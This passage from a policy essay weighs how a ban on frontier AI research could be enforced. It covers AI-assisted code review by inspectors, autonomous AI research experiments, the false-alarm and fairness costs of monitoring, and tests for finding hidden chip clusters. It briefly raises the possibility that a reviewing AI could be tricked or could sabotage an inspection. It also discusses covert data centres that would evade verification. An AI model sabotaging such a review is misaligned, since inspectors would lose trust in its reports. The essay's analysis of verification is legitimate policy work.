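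AI-assisted code review suits companies that have declared themselves to inspectors. An AI would read their code and experiment records and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Scher thinks it would be difficult for inspectors to be sure that the company had submitted all the relevant code, and that the reviewing AI was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the review.

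A review of training on monitored chips would catch people after they had developed a forbidden method. A group that had done so on a hidden cluster would want a much larger one to train a powerful model. If inspectors checked the code of every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, the group could not use its method on those chips. Scher concedes that this would not stop the group from using the method in a secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

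Non-proliferation of algorithms and data means keeping what AI companies already know from spreading. It would delay a covert project at first, but Scher notes that it would not help anyone tell whether the project had since made progress on its own.

Other mechanisms on the list have a mixed record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but no state has used that right. American intelligence agencies give their staff lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Scher ranked the mechanisms by informally judging their costs and benefits. Several would need years of development, and nobody has tested the mechanisms together on AI research.

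The strongest reason to think a ban could be enforced is that few people would be involved. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI, though the count could be as low as thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, assuming companies also stopped investing. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban.

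That estimate is about research. A person can keep a file without colleagues, a salary or investment, so a ban on possession would take away far less of what a violator needs.

### When AI systems do the research

A ban that relies on monitoring tens of thousands of experts assumes that progress needs experts. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the experts' work AI systems can now do. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had to turn a small "raw" model from Alibaba into a useful assistant. The raw model could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. Each copy had eight chips, public data and no research advice from people.

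After 104 hours, their model scored 48.2 on a set of tests they did not know existed. The raw model had scored 9.2, and Alibaba's own finished version scored 47.9. The campaign cost about $12,000. A law against teaching or publishing recipes for this stage of training would therefore achieve little while anyone could pay an AI system to work one out.

But the four copies already knew the basic methods from their training, so they did not have to rediscover them. Zhou and colleagues found that the copies had combined familiar techniques, settled on one approach early and tried few alternatives. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Final Scores*, which tested seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. The models usually produced working improvements, but only 3 of their 252 best solutions counted as new approaches. These tests ran in June and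 July 2026, and more capable models have appeared since.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested rediscovery more directly. They trained three small models to stop recalling a well-known algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and then gave them programming problems that required it. They repeated this for 20 algorithms. There were 9 algorithms that no model recovered without hints. When given a step-by-step description of the missing algorithm in plain words, two of the three models recovered all 20 at least once.

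The models may have kept traces of what they were supposed to forget, which would make them look more inventive than they were. They were also tiny by current standards, so the best models might do much better. For now, the evidence suggests that AI systems can easily reconstruct designs that combine published methods, but not most designs that depend on an original idea. The effect of the hints also shows that a small leak, such as an overheard explanation, could give a model the step it was unable to invent. Know-how already spreads between companies in this way.

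Officials could require the developer of a closed model such as Claude Opus 5.5 to block forbidden research, but that would not affect a model on someone's own chips. In *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight models worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun without human help. One run lasted 85.5 hours and set 19 records, each of which held up when averaged over eight repeat runs. One of the three models, Kimi K3, has more than two trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up over 2,000 gigabytes, but 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so somebody who wanted to stay under MIRI's limit would have to compress the model heavily or choose a smaller one. This obstacle will shrink as small models improve.

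Scher thinks automating AI research would help inspectors in one way, because people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring researchers. But it would weaken the methods he trusts most. A project with no scientists has few potential whistleblowers and nobody to interview, so inspectors would have to find its chips. He therefore suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. That would also make them worse at programming, one of their most popular uses.

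### What enforcement would cost

The more people the authorities monitor, the more innocent people they will flag. Suppose they monitor 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are breaking the law, with software that flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 27 violators and about 600 innocent people. If the authorities monitored 30 million software engineers to catch the same 30 violators, they would wrongly flag about 600,000. The error rates are invented, but any search for a rare offence in a large population has this problem. If a ban covered possession of a popular open-weight model, most of the people flagged would be guilty, but few of them would be dangerous.

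When far more people break a law than prosecutors can charge, prosecutors have to choose among them and may choose unfairly. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, was supposed to counter economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned what they had told funding agencies and employers. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) describes two of these cases. More than 170 professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed a letter supporting their colleague Gang Chen, an engineer, after he was arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case after a year. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu after his arrest and took him back after a judge dismissed the charges.

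The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal. In a survey of more than 1,300 US academics of Chinese heritage, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and almost two thirds worried about working with colleagues in China, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The survey cannot separate the initiative's effect from that of general tension between the two countries. But a possession offence would give prosecutors a charge they could bring against nearly any foreign engineer at an American AI laboratory.

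The US rules on dangerous pathogens give some idea of how a ban on AI designs could burden lawful research, because they restrict who may possess certain organisms. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues that compared research before and after Congress tightened those rules in 2002. Papers on anthrax bacteria per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3, and papers on Ebola virus fell from 14 to 6. Papers on an unregulated bacterium also fell, from 26 to 17, so something other than the rules was also making research more expensive. After adjusting for that general rise, a paper on anthrax cost about 3.7 times as much as before, and one on Ebola about 1.5 times as much.

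The total number of papers on both organisms rose because the government spent much more on studying them after the attacks of 2001. Dias and colleagues did not check whether laboratories had switched to more expensive kinds of work, so the rules may explain only part of the increase in cost per paper. Even so, these rules apply to a limited number of specialist laboratories that can register and hire safety officers. A student with a downloaded model has no such support and would probably drop a project rather than risk prosecution.

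These costs are hardest to justify for general training methods, which researchers use every day and inspectors are least able to detect.

### Tests that would narrow the disagreement

A hide-and-seek exercise would show whether small clusters are undetectable. A government could place 30 clusters of H100s in ordinary buildings, ten each with 8, 64 and 512 chips, and give inspectors three months to find them using electricity data, sales records and tip-offs. It should also count how many premises without a cluster they searched. Even if the inspectors found all ten clusters of one size, their true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, so a serious exercise would need more than ten of each size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster hidden on the seabed.

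A pilot of AI-assisted code review would be cheaper. An AI company could let outsiders plant a hundred forbidden methods in a copy of its code, some of them disguised, and publish how many the software detected and how often it raised a false alarm. Researchers could test rediscovery by training a capable model only on material from before a certain date and seeing which later methods it invented. This would avoid the main weakness of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because the model would never have learned those methods and so would not have to be made to forget them.

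Scher's estimate of 1% to 10% is harder to check before a ban exists. Governments could get some evidence from a narrower rule, such as restricted access to new pathogen data, by comparing papers, job advertisements and public code from before and after it took effect. This comparison would miss people who carried on in secret.

The most useful experiment would address the conflict between Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues. A large AI company could give an outside team eight H100s and a list of unpublished ideas, some that had worked at full scale in the company's own tests and some that had failed. If the team could tell which ideas had worked, chip controls would not stop important research, and a ban would depend mainly on researchers' willingness to obey it. If it could not, chip controls would already slow the research considerably, and there would be less reason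 to punish people for the files they keep.
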